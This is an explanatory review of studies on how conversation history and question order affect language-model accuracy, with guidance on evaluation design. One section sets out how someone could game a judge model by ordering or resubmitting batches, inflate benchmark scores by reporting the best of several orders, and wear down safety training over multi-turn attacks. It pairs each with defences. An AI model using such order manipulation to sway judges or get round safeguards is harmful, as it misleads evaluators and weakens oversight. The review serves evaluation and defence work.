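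More likely, the scoring software couldn't find an answer in many of the replies and marked them wrong. If the replies where it found an answer were at least as accurate as guesses, they made up at most 12.8/25, or 51%, of Gemini 1.5 Flash's replies. If they were as accurate as the replies after repeated instructions, they made up 12.8/43.8, or 29%.

Hankache and colleagues reached a similar conclusion after reading the replies. They name wrong formatting as the most important cause, including answers in LaTeX, a typesetting language. In other replies, the models chose the wrong option or got stuck repeating text. The paper doesn't report what share of the errors came from formatting, but the reminder recovered 31.0 of the 34.8 points that Gemini 1.5 Flash had lost, and about 16 of 19 points on average across the six models.

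The earlier answers were all in the required format, so copying their format would have prevented these mistakes. The failure looks more like losing track of an instruction than like the habit of Luchins's solvers.

The same experiment gives some evidence about length. The researchers also filled the history with shuffled passages from *Moby-Dick* and *Frankenstein*, or with real chats between other people and other models, and put the instructions next to the target question. At 64,000 tokens, the novels lowered the scores of five of the six models by 0.3 to 1.6 points, and the chats lowered the scores of the same five by 1.3 to 6.6 points. Conversation therefore seems to lower scores a little more than the same amount of prose, but with only three runs per condition, many of these differences could be noise.

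None of this loss came from the models' own mistakes, because the researchers took every earlier answer from existing datasets.

#### An earlier test of changing the subject

In *LLM Task Interference* (2024), Gupta, Sheth and colleagues had already run a similar test with much shorter histories. They gave four models six turns of one task, with correct answers, and then a question from a different task. After six news summaries, accuracy on abstract algebra fell by 8% in GPT-4, 10% in GPT-3.5, 19% in Llama 2 7B and 23% in Mistral 7B. But after six film reviews, Mistral's accuracy on the same algebra rose by 12%. The margins of error were wide (plus or minus 11 points for GPT-3.5's 10% drop), and when the final question was about a film review, all but one of the changes were under 3%.

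The researchers found that neither the length of the earlier replies nor how different the two tasks were explained much of why some task switches did more harm than others.

They also proposed a measure of sensitivity that needs no answer key:

$$\tau = \text{average of } \ln \frac{P(\text{reply} \mid \text{target question alone})}{P(\text{reply} \mid \text{target question, history})}$$

The reply here is the one the model gives in the isolated condition, so τ is an order effect on a logarithmic scale with the sign reversed. Its largest value for algebra, 31.5, came from Llama 2 after six other algebra questions, but the model's accuracy there changed by only about 1% on average. The history probably changed the wording of the model's replies far more than their correctness, which is another reason to separate format from ability.

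### One task spread over several messages

In real conversations, people often leave out details and add them later. *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2026) tested this by cutting complete instructions into pieces.

In one of their problems, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the model must work out how long he needs to have 60. Eight melt each hour, so he gains 12 an hour and needs five hours. In the divided version, the user first asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready, then supplies the facts one message at a time. If the melting is mentioned last, the model may already have answered "three hours" and then has to replace that answer.

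The researchers did this with about 600 instructions for six kinds of task, and ran each one ten times on each of 15 models. GPT-4o-mini played the user and chose which piece to reveal next. For comparison, the models also got, in separate runs, the original instruction in one message and all the pieces in one message. The second comparison shows whether the rewording itself hurt performance.

| GPT-4.1's score | Original instruction | All pieces in one message | One piece per message |
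|---|---|---|---|
| Writing Python code | 96.6 | 88.7 | 72.6 |
| Database queries | 93.0 | 86.5 | 46.0 |
| Calls to other software | 94.7 | 98.5 | 62.9 |
| School mathematics | 91.7 | 89.7 | 70.7 |

Across all models and tasks, performance was 39% lower with one piece per message than with the original instruction. With all the pieces in one message, the models kept 95.1% of their original performance, so rewording explains little of the loss. The scoring even favoured sending one piece per message, because a model could answer after every message and got credit for its best attempt.

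The performance of the two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, fell about as much as that of the others. Their replies were also a third longer, which left more room for assumptions the user had never made.

#### Less able or less reliable?

Laban and colleagues divide the loss into changes in *aptitude*, a model's 90th-percentile score over repeated attempts at an instruction, and *unreliability*, the gap between its 90th- and 10th-percentile scores. Aptitude fell by 16% on average, while unreliability more than doubled. They conclude that the models can still do the tasks but succeed much less consistently.

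This conclusion follows partly from how the paper measures aptitude and unreliability. Most of the tasks score an answer as right or wrong, so a model that solves a problem in only a few of its ten attempts can still get full marks for aptitude. A fall in its chance of success from 95% to 50% would count almost entirely as unreliability. The finding that the same request often works on one try and fails on another is still useful, and it supports the researchers' advice to start again in a new session.

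#### What the researchers blame

"LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation" lists four causes of the decline. Models answer before they have all the facts, rely too heavily on their earlier wrong attempts, neglect messages in the middle of the conversation, and write too much. As evidence for the first cause, Llama 3.1 8B scored 16.1 when its first attempt came in the first fifth of the conversation and 39.7 when it came in the last fifth. This is only a correlation, and the problems that invite an early answer may differ from the others in ways that affect the score.

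Two variations give more evidence about the cause. In one, the user repeated all the earlier requirements in every new message. In the other, the user added a final message saying that the earlier answers were wrong and listing every requirement again. Both improved performance, but neither brought it back to the level reached when a single message contained all the requirements.

After the final list, the latest message contains everything the model needs, so any remaining loss must come from the rest of the conversation, which is largely the model's own replies. Length is unlikely to explain this loss. Most of these conversations fitted within 8,000 tokens, and in a smaller test with two models, splitting an instruction into just two messages caused a large drop.

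### Taking the model's replies out

Huang and colleagues tested this more directly with the divided mathematics problems. When they kept the user's messages but replaced each of the model's earlier replies with a short placeholder, accuracy partly recovered.

The recovery must come from removing the replies, because the user's facts were still spread over several messages. The remaining loss may come from the facts being spread out.

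In the conversations that improved, the earlier replies had done harm in several ways. A detail the model invented early on could remain for several turns and end up in the final answer. In another case, flawed reasoning led the model to declare the problem impossible.

Deleting replies worked less well on real conversations, modestly lowering answer quality. Real users refer back to what the model wrote, for example by asking it to replace the second reference in a list. Summarizing each earlier reply in one sentence worked better, and often better than keeping the full text. GPT-5 judged the quality of the answers in these comparisons.

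#### How often does a reply spoil a later one?

Huang and colleagues also used Claude Haiku 4.5 to look for harmful carry-over in 150 real conversations, with GPT-5.2 writing the answers. Claude flagged 104 of 729 turns (14.3%), spread over 59 conversations. The most common problem was that the model kept to the content or style of an earlier reply when the user had asked for something else. For example, when one user asked for reflections on a piece of code, a small Qwen model wrote another version of the code.

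To check whether length caused the problems, they replaced the earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length and regenerated the flagged answers. Every problem disappeared in the 96 flagged turns in the three main categories.

This shows that the extra text alone did not produce the errors. But it is weaker evidence than a perfect score suggests. An answer can't repeat a false fact from an earlier reply once that reply is removed, so the judge had little left to find. Some of the problems might also have disappeared if GPT-5.2 had answered again with the same history, which would have been a useful control.

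### Contextual inertia

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Contextual Inertia*, measured the share of errors that come from earlier replies. They use *contextual inertia* to mean a model's tendency to stick to its earlier reasoning when new information should change it. They studied problems given in pieces, as Laban had, and problems in which the user starts with some wrong values and corrects them one by one.

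They collected conversations that ended in a wrong answer and had GPT-4o sort the failures into three groups:

- an earlier reply was wrong, and the model carried the mistake forward
- an earlier reply looked correct but misled the model once new facts arrived
- the earlier replies were fine, and the model went wrong on the last turn

Between 70% and 90% of the failures fell into the first two groups. The researchers used only problems that the model solved more than 70% of the time when it got all the facts at once, so the conversation caused most of these failures.

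Still, this evidence comes from one model's reading of transcripts, not from an experiment. When a user gives a problem in pieces, nearly every early answer is wrong or incomplete because the model doesn't have all the facts yet. A judge that looks for an earlier mistake will therefore almost always find one, whether or not it caused the final error. Deleting the earlier replies from these conversations would show how many of the errors depended on them.

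The researchers also compared each final answer with the reply before it. The two were usually very similar, and about equally so for right and wrong answers. They take this as a sign that models reuse their earlier reasoning without checking it. But a model that correctly adds one new fact to a good partial solution will also write something similar to its last reply, so the similarity alone doesn't show a fault.

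#### Training against it

Their remedy makes use of the fact that the model can solve the problem when it gets all the facts at once. They collected histories on which the model did worse than it did with the complete problem, had it write several final answers to each, and rewarded the better ones:

$$\text{reward} = \text{correctness} + \alpha \times \text{anchor}$$

Correctness is 1 or 0. The *anchor* is the average probability (a geometric mean) that the original model would give to each token of the answer if it had seen the complete problem in one message. An answer therefore scores higher if it resembles what the model would have written without the earlier turns. The weight α is small enough that a correct answer always scores higher than a wrong one.

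| Accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B | Before training | Rewarded for correctness only | Rewarded for correctness and anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics in pieces | 63.8% | 80.3% | 85.7% |
| Code in pieces | 31.2% | 33.6% | 35.0% |
| Mathematics with corrections | 66.9% | 83.6% | 82.2% |

Most of the gain came from ordinary reinforcement learning on these conversations. Adding the anchor increased the gain in most cases. Training on the anchor alone worked about as well, so the anchor is most useful where there is no automatic way to check answers.

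After training, Qwen2.5-7B did as well on mathematics problems given in pieces as on complete ones. On code, it still reached only 60% of its single-message score, up from 53%. The training used only mathematics, so the remaining gap on code may be due more to the training examples than to code itself. The result shows that a model can learn to do well despite a bad history, but not whether it learned to rely less on its old replies or to gather scattered facts better, because either would earn the reward.

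### Newer models and harmless questions

The models in Laban's study date from 2025 or earlier. In *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.6-Luna, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Claude Sonnet 5, on adapted versions of 414 of the same tasks. They also added a condition in which the user asks two questions that don't change the task. For example, in a problem about a chef who buys four bags of onions, the user asks how the number of bags is used in the calculation and why it matters.

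The averages for each kind of task in the next table come from the paper's results for the individual models.

| Mean accuracy of eight models | One message | In pieces | In pieces, with two neutral questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 86.9% | 74.8% | 62.8% |
| Mathematics | 93.6% | 64.1% | 62.0% |
| Calls to other software | 94.8% | 45.6% | 41.5% |
| Database queries | 91.5% | 38.7% | 38.7% |
| All tasks | 91.7% | 55.4% | 51.0% |

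Splitting the task lowered scores by 36.3 points, and the neutral questions lowered them by another 4.4. The effect of the neutral questions varied by task, from no difference on databases to a 12-point drop on code. Most of the drop on code came from a few models, such as Claude Sonnet 5, which fell from 88% to 58%.

GPT-5.6-Luna and DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored at least 85% on code in every condition that spread the task over several messages. GPT-5.6-Luna lost only 3 points when the code task came in pieces, while GPT-4.1 had lost 24 in Laban's test. But on database queries, GPT-5.6-Luna fell from 94% to 43%, a drop similar to GPT-4.1's. The researchers suggest that recent work on coding agents may have made models more robust on code but not on other tasks.

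Five of the eight models scored between 42% and 43% on the database tasks, although they range from fairly small open models to GPT-5.6-Luna. When such different models score almost the same, something in the tasks or the scoring may be limiting them. Unlike Laban, these researchers scored only the final reply, so a model that got the query right early and then spoiled it got no credit. They also didn't test the models with all the pieces in one message. Laban's version of that control suggests that the rewording does little harm, but nobody has checked this for the newer models. We therefore can't attribute all 36 points to the models' earlier answers.

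#### Proposals the user took back

In another condition, the user proposed a change and then rejected it. Accuracy was 8.1 points lower than without the proposal, even though the correct answer stayed the same. In one problem, Jairus earns $0.80 per task and Jenny $0.50, and each does 20 tasks. The user suggested $0.90 for Jairus, then withdrew it. GPT-5.6-Luna used $0.90 anyway and answered that Jairus earns $8 more than Jenny, when the correct answer is $6.

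Here the misleading number came from the user. When the researchers put the whole task, the proposal and the rejection into a single message, accuracy still fell by 7.5 points. So this kind of mistake hardly depends on the model's replies, or even on there being a conversation. But repetition makes it worse. In four models, accuracy fell by 20.8 points after four rejected proposals, compared with 8.1 points after four rounds of neutral questions.

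### An outdated answer or a lost question?

The studies so far don't clearly show whether a model follows its old answer or fails to put the request back together. *When History Helps and Hurts* (Sun, Gu and colleagues, 2026), which uses pictures, video and sound, comes closer to separating the two.

In their task, the user asks a question about one clip and later asks the same question about another. The researchers built the conversations in pairs. Both conversations in a pair use the same question and second clip, but the correct answers for the two clips match in only one of the conversations. A model that repeats its first answer will be right about the second clip in that conversation and wrong in the other.

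In long conversations with open-ended answers, the median accuracy of 13 models was 79.5% when the old answer was still correct and 48.5% when it wasn't. The 31-point gap overstates the harm from repeating old answers, because repetition raises the first score as well as lowering the second. Both scores were well below the models' accuracy when they got the question and the clip together.

Neutralising the old answer in the history raised accuracy in only one of three models and lowered it in the other two, even though the errors look like a strong pull toward that answer. Restating the question worked much better, raising Qwen3-Omni's accuracy from 81.8% to 95.2%. The model could repeat the question 96.8% of the time when asked, so its difficulty was in applying the question to the new clip, not in recalling it.

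In the multiple-choice version, too, much of the apparent interference from the history went away once the user put the necessary text next to the target question, as in Hankache's quiz. The user's last message originally didn't repeat the options, so the model had to find what each letter stood for earlier in the conversation. When the old answer no longer fitted, repeating the question raised Qwen3-Omni's accuracy from 57.8% to 72.7%, and repeating the options raised it to 99.2%.

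The researchers neutralised the old answer but left the old clip in the history, so the model may have kept answering about the wrong clip. Even so, the result is a reason not to blame every repeated answer on the earlier reply.

### Dividing the decline

None of these studies varies all the possible causes on the same tasks, so their figures can't be combined into a single breakdown. The causes also overlap. A model that lacks a fact will guess, and that guess can then mislead it on later questions.

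Earlier answers seem to cause little of the decline when the target question is self-contained and the instructions are next to it. But when a task comes in pieces, the model's own replies cause a real part of the decline. The best evidence for this is that performance improves when those replies are removed. The 70–90% figure is weaker evidence because it relies on a model's judgment.

| Possible cause | Main evidence | How much it seems to matter |
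|---|---|---|
| Missing or scattered information | Repeating the requirements helped in Laban and colleagues' test, and restating the question helped in Sun and colleagues' | Probably a lot when the request is spread over several messages |
| Length | In Hankache and colleagues' test, 64,000 tokens of novels cost five of six models less than 2 points | Little in these experiments |
| Format | Three models scored below chance after the quiz, and repeating the instructions restored most of the loss | Most of the drop after the quiz |
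| Inherited errors | Accuracy on divided mathematics problems partly recovered when Huang and colleagues removed the replies | A real part of the loss on divided tasks, of unknown size |
| Repeated pattern | With length held constant, Sinha and colleagues' models made more new mistakes when the history contained more errors | Shown for running sums, but not measured separately in these conversations |

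## Can someone exploit question order on purpose?

Someone with a stake in the answer could choose the question order that favours them. How much they gain depends on which part of the order they control and how close the decision already was. This is an inference, because almost all the measurements come from orders that were random or that researchers chose to study the effect.

### Submitting work to a judge model

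When a judge model grades 25 items in one prompt, it can read them all before grading any. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Judged in Company*, measured this effect in five open models with 4 to 9 billion parameters. Each model graded the same 2,000 items alone and in different random batches of 25. For harmful comments and short student answers, a new random batch changed 11–22% of the decisions. Trivial changes, such as renaming the items' labels or rewording the instruction, changed at most 8.4%. For star ratings of reviews, an easier task, a new batch changed only 2.9–3.9%.

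One student correctly wrote that an organism's optimum condition lies within its range of tolerance. Qwen3-4B marked the answer correct when grading it alone and in one random batch, but only partly correct in two other batches.

A student who hands in one answer can't exploit question order, because someone else decides which batch it goes into. A company that submits a whole batch of advertisements for approval has more control. It should probably put its weakest items first, because a strong opening lowers later grades, an effect called threshold priming. But it would have to test the particular judge model first, because models respond differently to batches. In Xie and Alanwar's test, Gemma-4 flagged 49% of the comments as harmful when it graded them alone and 31% in batches, while GLM-4 flagged 48% either way. Controlling the order would probably help the company more than choosing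 the items, because only about 17% of the variation between batches came from which items shared the prompt.

Someone who can resubmit an item doesn't need that knowledge. If the item passes in 20% of random batches, the chance that it passes at least once in five tries is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. If it passes in only one in a thousand batches, five tries raise the chance to just 0.5%.

Borderline items gain most from a planned order too. If a good place in the batch adds 3 marks out of 100 and the pass mark is 60, it rescues an essay worth 58 and does nothing for one worth 40. Even so, a small effect on scores can change many decisions. In Xie and Alanwar's statistical model, if the batch accounts for a small share $D$ of the variance in scores and the cut-off is at the median, then

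$$\text{share of decisions that differ between two batches} \approx \frac{\sqrt{2D}}{\pi}$$

With $D$ at 1%, this gives 4.5% of decisions. The square root appears because the number of items close enough to the cut-off to cross it grows with the typical size of the shift, which is a standard deviation rather than a variance.

The judge's confidence is a poor predictor of which decisions a new batch will change. On comments and student answers, a new batch changed 14–38% of the decisions the judge had been unsure about when it graded the item alone, and 6–21% of those it had been sure about.

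#### What it costs to keep items apart

The most reliable defence is a separate session for each item. The model must then process the instructions again every time, but providers charge much less for text the model has recently processed (prompt caching). If the instructions have $S$ tokens, the item has $L$, and cached text costs a fraction $c$ of the normal price, an item graded alone costs $cS + L$. In a batch of $k$ items without caching, each item costs $S/k + L$. The table applies Xie and Alanwar's formulas to instructions of 5,000 tokens and items of 200, with cached text at a tenth of the normal price.

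| How the judge grades | Cost per item, in full-price input tokens |
|---|---|
| Alone, no caching | 5,200 |
| Alone, instructions cached | 700 |
| Batches of 25, no caching | 400 |
| Batches of 25, instructions cached | 220 |

These figures leave out the cost of the model's output and the one-time charge for storing the instructions. For a team that runs its own model, cached text costs almost nothing, so separate sessions cost about as much as cached batches.

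Grading each item in a separate session prevents anyone from influencing its verdict through the choice of neighbouring items, but it doesn't always give better verdicts. Xie and Alanwar compared separate grading with the majority verdict from fifteen random batches. Where the two disagreed, the majority verdict matched the human label more often in four of ten combinations of model and task.

If the items have to stay in batches, someone other than the submitter should shuffle them and mix in other people's work. This takes very little effort and prevents a submitter from planning an advantage. A submitter can still get a favorable batch by luck, so the operator also has to limit resubmissions. Grading each batch in nine orders and taking the majority verdict reduces the effect of luck, but it takes nine times as much grading and still left 52–60% of the disagreements between batches.

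An operator can also check a batch by asking again about some of its items, each in a clean session, which takes one extra call per item. Rechecking a random sample would show how often the batch changes a verdict, without any human labels. Rechecking only the items the judge was unsure about would miss many of those changes. The second call should omit the first verdict, since Kapetanovic and colleagues found no instruction that reliably stopped it from influencing the new one.

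Whoever writes a marking guide also chooses the order of its criteria, and that order can affect the marks. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) compared judging several criteria in one call with judging them separately. Judging them together lowered accuracy in seven of eight settings. It also made the smaller of the two judge models more lenient overall, and how much more depended on a criterion's position in the list.

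### A pollster who decides what to ask first

In an episode of the BBC comedy *Yes, Prime Minister*, a civil servant explains how to get opposite poll results on bringing back national service by asking leading questions first. The polling company Ipsos put those questions to 2,158 British adults in February 2024. Ipsos describes the poll in *Yes Prime Minister, questionnaire design matters*, and Brody (2024) gives the results in *Yes, Prime Minister, question order does matter*.

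| Earlier questions | For national service | Unsure | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Youth unemployment, crime and discipline | 45% | 17% | 38% |
| War, weapons and forced service | 34% | 18% | 48% |

The trick worked, but the earlier questions may not fully explain the result. In the last question, Ipsos asked the first group whether they would be *in favour* of national service and the second group whether they would *oppose* it. People who tend to agree with whatever an interviewer suggests would produce the same pattern. Ipsos would have had to ask both groups the same final question to separate the two causes.

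Another poll, which Ipsos (2024) ran for the *New York Times* in May 2024, changed only the question order between two random groups of 407 registered voters. One group chose between Joe Biden and Donald Trump, and then from a longer list that included Robert F. Kennedy Jr. The other group got the longer list first. Kennedy had 13% when the two-way question came first and 7% when the longer list came first.

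A rough calculation from the 6-point gap puts the true difference between about 1 and 11 points. Each group's margin of error was also 6 points, but that margin applies to shares near 50%, and smaller shares vary less. Biden's lead in the two-way question was 2 points in one group and 4 in the other, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

A pollster who wanted Kennedy to look strong would therefore ask the two-way question first. This could matter if a debate admitted only candidates polling at least 10%. Both polls were open experiments, so they show that a dishonest pollster could do this, but not that any pollster has.

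The main defence is disclosure. Ipsos says that British Polling Council rules require members to publish all relevant questions in the order they asked them. This takes a pollster almost no effort, but it only helps if readers look at the questionnaire. A pollster can also give random halves of the sample different orders, but the results from each half are less precise. In the Kennedy poll, the margin of error for all adults was 3.3 points in the full sample and 5 points in each half.

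### A developer who reports the best of ten orders

A developer can benefit from order without changing the model. Many benchmarks put a few solved examples before each question, and their order can change the score. Suppose a model averages 70% over all possible orders, with a standard deviation of 2 points. The developer runs the test with the examples in ten random orders and publishes the highest score.

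If the scores follow a normal distribution, the expected value of the highest of $n$ is

$$E[\text{best of } n] = \mu + e_n\,\sigma$$

where $\mu$ is the average, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation and $e_n$ is the expected maximum of $n$ draws from a standard normal distribution. For ten draws, $e_n$ is 1.54, so the published score will be about 70 + 1.54 × 2 = 73.1%.

| Orders tried | Average gain from reporting the best |
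|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points |
| 2 | 1.1 points |
| 5 | 2.3 points |
| 10 | 3.1 points |
| 100 | 5.0 points |

All ten scores are real, and the bias comes entirely from choosing which one to publish. A rival model of the same quality, tested once, would lose this comparison ten times in eleven, because each of the eleven scores is equally likely to be the highest and ten of them are the developer's. A developer can also make this selection unintentionally, by trying several prompts while fixing a problem and keeping the one that seems to work.

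A standard deviation of 2 points is an assumption, and real effects can be much larger. In one test in *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), a model answered the same 1,000 MMLU questions five times, each time after the same five examples in a different order. Its accuracy ranged from 35.8% to 69.8%, and the examples' original order gave the lowest score. The test used one model and one prompt, so it doesn't show how large the effect usually is.

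*Equal Ranking Quality, Different Decisions* (2026) compares two ranking systems, and order did not change which one won. One system's score depended on the order of the items it ranked, while the other system scored each item alone. On two collections, the first system's scores over ten orders varied by more than the average gap between the systems, yet the same system led every time. A range wider than the gap need not reverse the result, because the worst order falls below the average by only part of the range. A developer could still have exaggerated or hidden much of the lead by choosing the order.

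Comparisons between closely matched models are easier to manipulate. *There Is No Neutral Harness* (2026) examines choices that benchmarks often leave open, such as whether to shuffle the answer options. The questions that best separate models were also the most sensitive to these choices. They averaged 0.96 on a scale of this sensitivity, compared with 0.85 for the whole benchmark.

Order can also inflate a published result by accident. The first version of *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (2026) trained a model to pick the better of two replies, then tested it with the better reply always first. A positive score meant the model picked the first reply, and the model had learned to add about 1.26 to its scores on average, whatever the replies contained. If the content of a pair moved the score by −0.5, toward the worse reply, the total was still +0.76 and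 counted as correct. Testing each pair in both orders revealed the problem but took twice as many runs.

Similarly, a benchmark's organiser can fix the question orders before anyone sees a score, and report the average score across them. Using one fixed order takes no extra computing, but chance still raises or lowers each model's score, and a developer who knows the order can adjust a prompt to suit it. Averaging ten orders takes ten times as much computing and cuts the standard deviation due to order from 2 points to about 0.6.

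### A user of a safety-trained model

OpenAI acknowledges in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations because parts of the model's safety training may degrade.

Developers therefore test whole conversations as well as single requests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests with simulated attackers that could change their approach each turn in response to the model's answers. If an attacker gets $n$ attempts, the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. A model with a 99% chance of resisting each independent attempt would resist all 100 attempts only about 37% of the time, so an average over attempts would make it look safer than this scoring does.

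OpenAI reports that Astra did better than the company's earlier models on this test, which used attackers quite unlike those in Astra's training. The test covered the model alone, without the safeguards OpenAI adds in its products. It does not isolate the effect of order, because the attackers also changed what they asked.

Multi-turn tests take more work than single-request tests, because each one needs a full conversation and a person or another model to play the user. But the two kinds of test can give different results. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, the model gave undesirable replies to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models did, but it did about as well as Mythos 5 over several turns. Safety instructions in the system prompt of Anthropic's chat service improved the results in both kinds of test.

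A company could also check a risky request by running it again in a clean session. This takes one extra call and removes the influence of the earlier turns, but it also removes evidence of what the user intends. OpenAI's tests for Astra include conversations about self-harm and violence in which the user's intent isn't clear from any single message, so a check limited to the last message would miss the danger.

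OpenAI gives the model short summaries of safety-related context from earlier conversations. With GPT-5.5 Instant, OpenAI found that these summaries improved safe responses by 52% in cases involving harm to others and by 39% in cases involving suicide or self-harm. The summaries scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so they can introduce some errors.

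## How to design an evaluation around order effects

An evaluation can measure how well a model answers a question asked by itself or in the middle of a session. The two results can differ widely, as they did in Laban's test of requests split over several messages. Someone choosing a model to mark single essays should test it on isolated questions, while someone building a chat assistant should test it in conversations.

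To measure how well a model answers each question on its own, the evaluator starts a new session for each one. Some products carry notes from one conversation to the next, and an agent may leave files behind, so the evaluator also has to turn off memory and reset the files between questions. The order of the questions then can't affect the answers.

To measure performance within a session, the evaluator needs histories like those in actual use, ideally taken from real logs. Giving every model the same history, including the earlier replies, suits a test of what causes the errors because it makes the comparison clean, though a given model might never have written those replies. Letting each model write its own replies suits a test of overall performance, because a model that goes wrong early then faces a harder history later, and a buyer would want to know about that. The same effect makes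 the cause of a low score hard to find.

### When questions have to share a session

Some questions have to share a session, for instance when a judge model needs to compare items. Shuffling the items stops order effects from favouring the same ones every time, though it doesn't remove the effects.

In *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges*, Li and Ding (2026) had three judge models accept or reject the same 30 research proposals in 200 random orders. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 73.0% of the proposals that came right after a rejection and 66.6% of those that came right after an acceptance. Random orders spread this effect about evenly over the proposals, so their average scores still ranked them fairly. The evaluator has to draw a new order for each session, because reusing one random order is as arbitrary as using alphabetical order.

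The answer key needs balancing too. If 80% of the right answers are yes, a bias toward answering yes will raise a model's score. Equal numbers of each answer are not enough, because a key can have 25 of each letter and still group all the As together. A random key for 100 four-option questions will contain, on average, about one run of four or more identical answers, so an evaluator who wants no long runs has to check for them.

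Interleaving means mixing questions with different expected answers instead of grouping them. When Temkit interleaved good and bad items in one conversation, the share of "no" verdicts stopped rising during the session. A judge with no memory would also show no rise, but the verdicts overall still differed from those the models gave when they judged each item in isolation. Strict alternation is also a poor idea, because a model can continue the "yes, no, yes, no" pattern.

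#### A design for four conditions

Counterbalancing goes further than shuffling, because the evaluator plans the orders. Suppose a session has four blocks of questions: arithmetic (A), translation (B), code (C) and film reviews (D). Four orders are enough to balance them:

| Session | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | D | C |
| 2 | B | C | A | D |
| 3 | C | D | B | A |
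| 4 | D | A | C | B |

Each block appears once in every position and comes immediately after every other block exactly once. Translation, for example, follows arithmetic in session 1, film reviews in session 3 and code in session 4. *Bayesian Crossover Designs for Generalized Linear Models* (2016) calls this a Williams square. E. J. Williams, who published such designs in 1949, showed that one square is enough for an even number of conditions but an odd number requires two, according to *The Design of Order-of-Addition Experiments* (2017).

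The square balances only immediate neighbours. For example, code never comes two places after arithmetic. If answers from further back matter too, balancing four conditions takes three squares, or 12 orders.

A Williams square also can't measure the effect of a run of the same condition, because no condition follows itself. For that, an evaluator needs what *Statistical Methods for Crossover Trials* (2024) calls a strongly balanced design. With two conditions, the orders ABBA, BAAB, AABB and BBAA form such a design. Across these four sessions, each condition follows itself three times and the other condition three times.

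Planned orders don't always beat random ones by much. Li and Ding simulated a judge picking the best of six items, using settings they estimated from real models. For the judge based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a Williams square raised the chance of picking the right item by 1.2 to 3.1 percentage points over random orders. For the judge based on Gemini 2.5 Flash, it made no detectable difference.

Most of the gain came from the first position. In the simulated Claude judge, an item of typical quality had a 91% chance of acceptance if it came first and 42% if it came second. A simpler remedy might be to open every session with an unscored practice item, though Li and Ding did not test this.

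### Does removing order bias take factorial time?

Four blocks have only 24 possible orders, so an evaluator could try them all. Ten questions have 3,628,800 orders, and 25 have about 1.6 × 10²⁵, which is too many to run.

In *Bias by Necessity*, Wu, Guo and Yiu (2026) present a theorem that removing order bias exactly, by averaging a model's answers over all orders of *n* items, takes a number of model runs that grows as *n* factorial. Their proof is that the average has *n*! terms and each term takes a run. This is right if we know nothing else about the model, because any order left out could have produced a different answer.

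But the theorem covers only one method. If the evaluator sorts the items alphabetically before every run, the model gets the same input whatever order they arrived in, and this takes only one run. Sorting makes the result consistent, but the item at the top may still have an unfair advantage. If the items don't need to be compared, the evaluator can give each one a new session, which takes *n* runs for *n* items and prevents them from influencing each other.

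Exactness is also worth very little here. The same theorem says that averaging over $k$ random orders leaves a typical error of at most

$$\frac{1}{2\sqrt{k}}$$

in the probability of an answer. With 100 orders, that is 5 percentage points, and with 2,500 it is 1 point. (The paper puts the number for 1 point at around ten thousand, but its own formula gives 2,500.) This is the worst case, in which the order completely determines the answer. If the probability varies between orders with a standard deviation of 10 points, 100 orders are enough to reach 1 point.

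The remaining error is random, although Wu and colleagues call it "residual bias", and it shrinks further when the evaluator averages over questions. If a benchmark has 470 questions, each run once in its own independently drawn order, random ordering adds a typical error of at most 50/√470, or 2.3 points, to the mean score.

The paper also argues that order effects are inevitable in models that read from left to right. However, its proof assumes that the output depends on position as well as content, which is most of what it is meant to prove, and the theorem gives no minimum size for the effect. The paper's advice to randomise the order and combine the results is sound, and following it takes far less than factorial time.

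### A test that breaks the pattern

An evaluation can also test order effects directly, by checking whether a model keeps following a pattern from earlier questions when the content of the next question contradicts it, as Luchins's solvers did on puzzle 9.

A version with four-option questions could work like this:

1. Choose target questions that the model usually gets right in isolation, but not always. The example below uses one whose right answer is C.
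2. Put runs of 2, 5 and 10 easy questions before the target, all with the right answer B. The target with no history supplies length 0.
3. Ask the same target after mixed histories of 2, 5 and 10 questions, whose right answers vary.
4. Ask it again after runs of 2, 5 and 10 questions whose right answer is C, so that the target doesn't break the run.

That makes ten sessions for each target. The letters should rotate across targets so that each letter is equally often the run's answer and the correct answer.

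With invented numbers, the results at length 5 might look like this:

| Before the target | C, the right answer | B | Other wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 80% | 7% | 13% |
| Five mixed answers | 76% | 8% | 16% |
| Five Bs | 68% | 18% | 14% |
| Five Cs | 86% | 5% | 9% |

Comparing the share of B answers after a run of Bs with the share after a mixed history isolates pattern continuation. The share rises from 8% after the mixed history to 18% after the run of Bs. Both histories have the same length and the same kind of question, so the difference has to come from the answers they contain.

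Comparing accuracy after the run with accuracy on the target alone would mix the effect of the run with the effect of having any history. Accuracy is 12 points lower after the run, but it is also 4 points lower after a mixed history, so 4 of the 12 points come from having any history.

The run of Cs tests whether a pull toward the repeated answer explains the errors. Such a pull should lower accuracy when the target's correct answer differs from the run's and raise it when they match. If accuracy fell after both runs, something else about runs would be causing the errors. If the model chose B less often after five Bs than after the mixed history, the run would be pushing it away from the repeated answer, as happened with most of Armstrong's instruction-tuned models. The analysis should therefore allow for an effect in either direction.

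#### Making the histories match

With multiple-choice questions, the evaluator can use the same questions in all three histories and reorder only the options, so that the correct answer is always B or varies between letters. The text of the three histories is then almost identical. Testing the effect of a repeated method, as in the water jar problems, takes more work because the mixed history needs problems of similar difficulty that require different methods.

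The kind of question in the control matters. Temkit replaced 50 balanced judgments of code with 50 factual questions and answers, such as the capital of France. GPT-4.1 Nano's verdicts on the target code then differed from its isolated verdicts by 5 points instead of 30, and Llama 3.2 3B's by 18 instead of 45. Most of the shift therefore came from having judged other code. An evaluator who used only trivia as the control for a run of code judgments would blame the run for an effect that any series of code judgments would produce.

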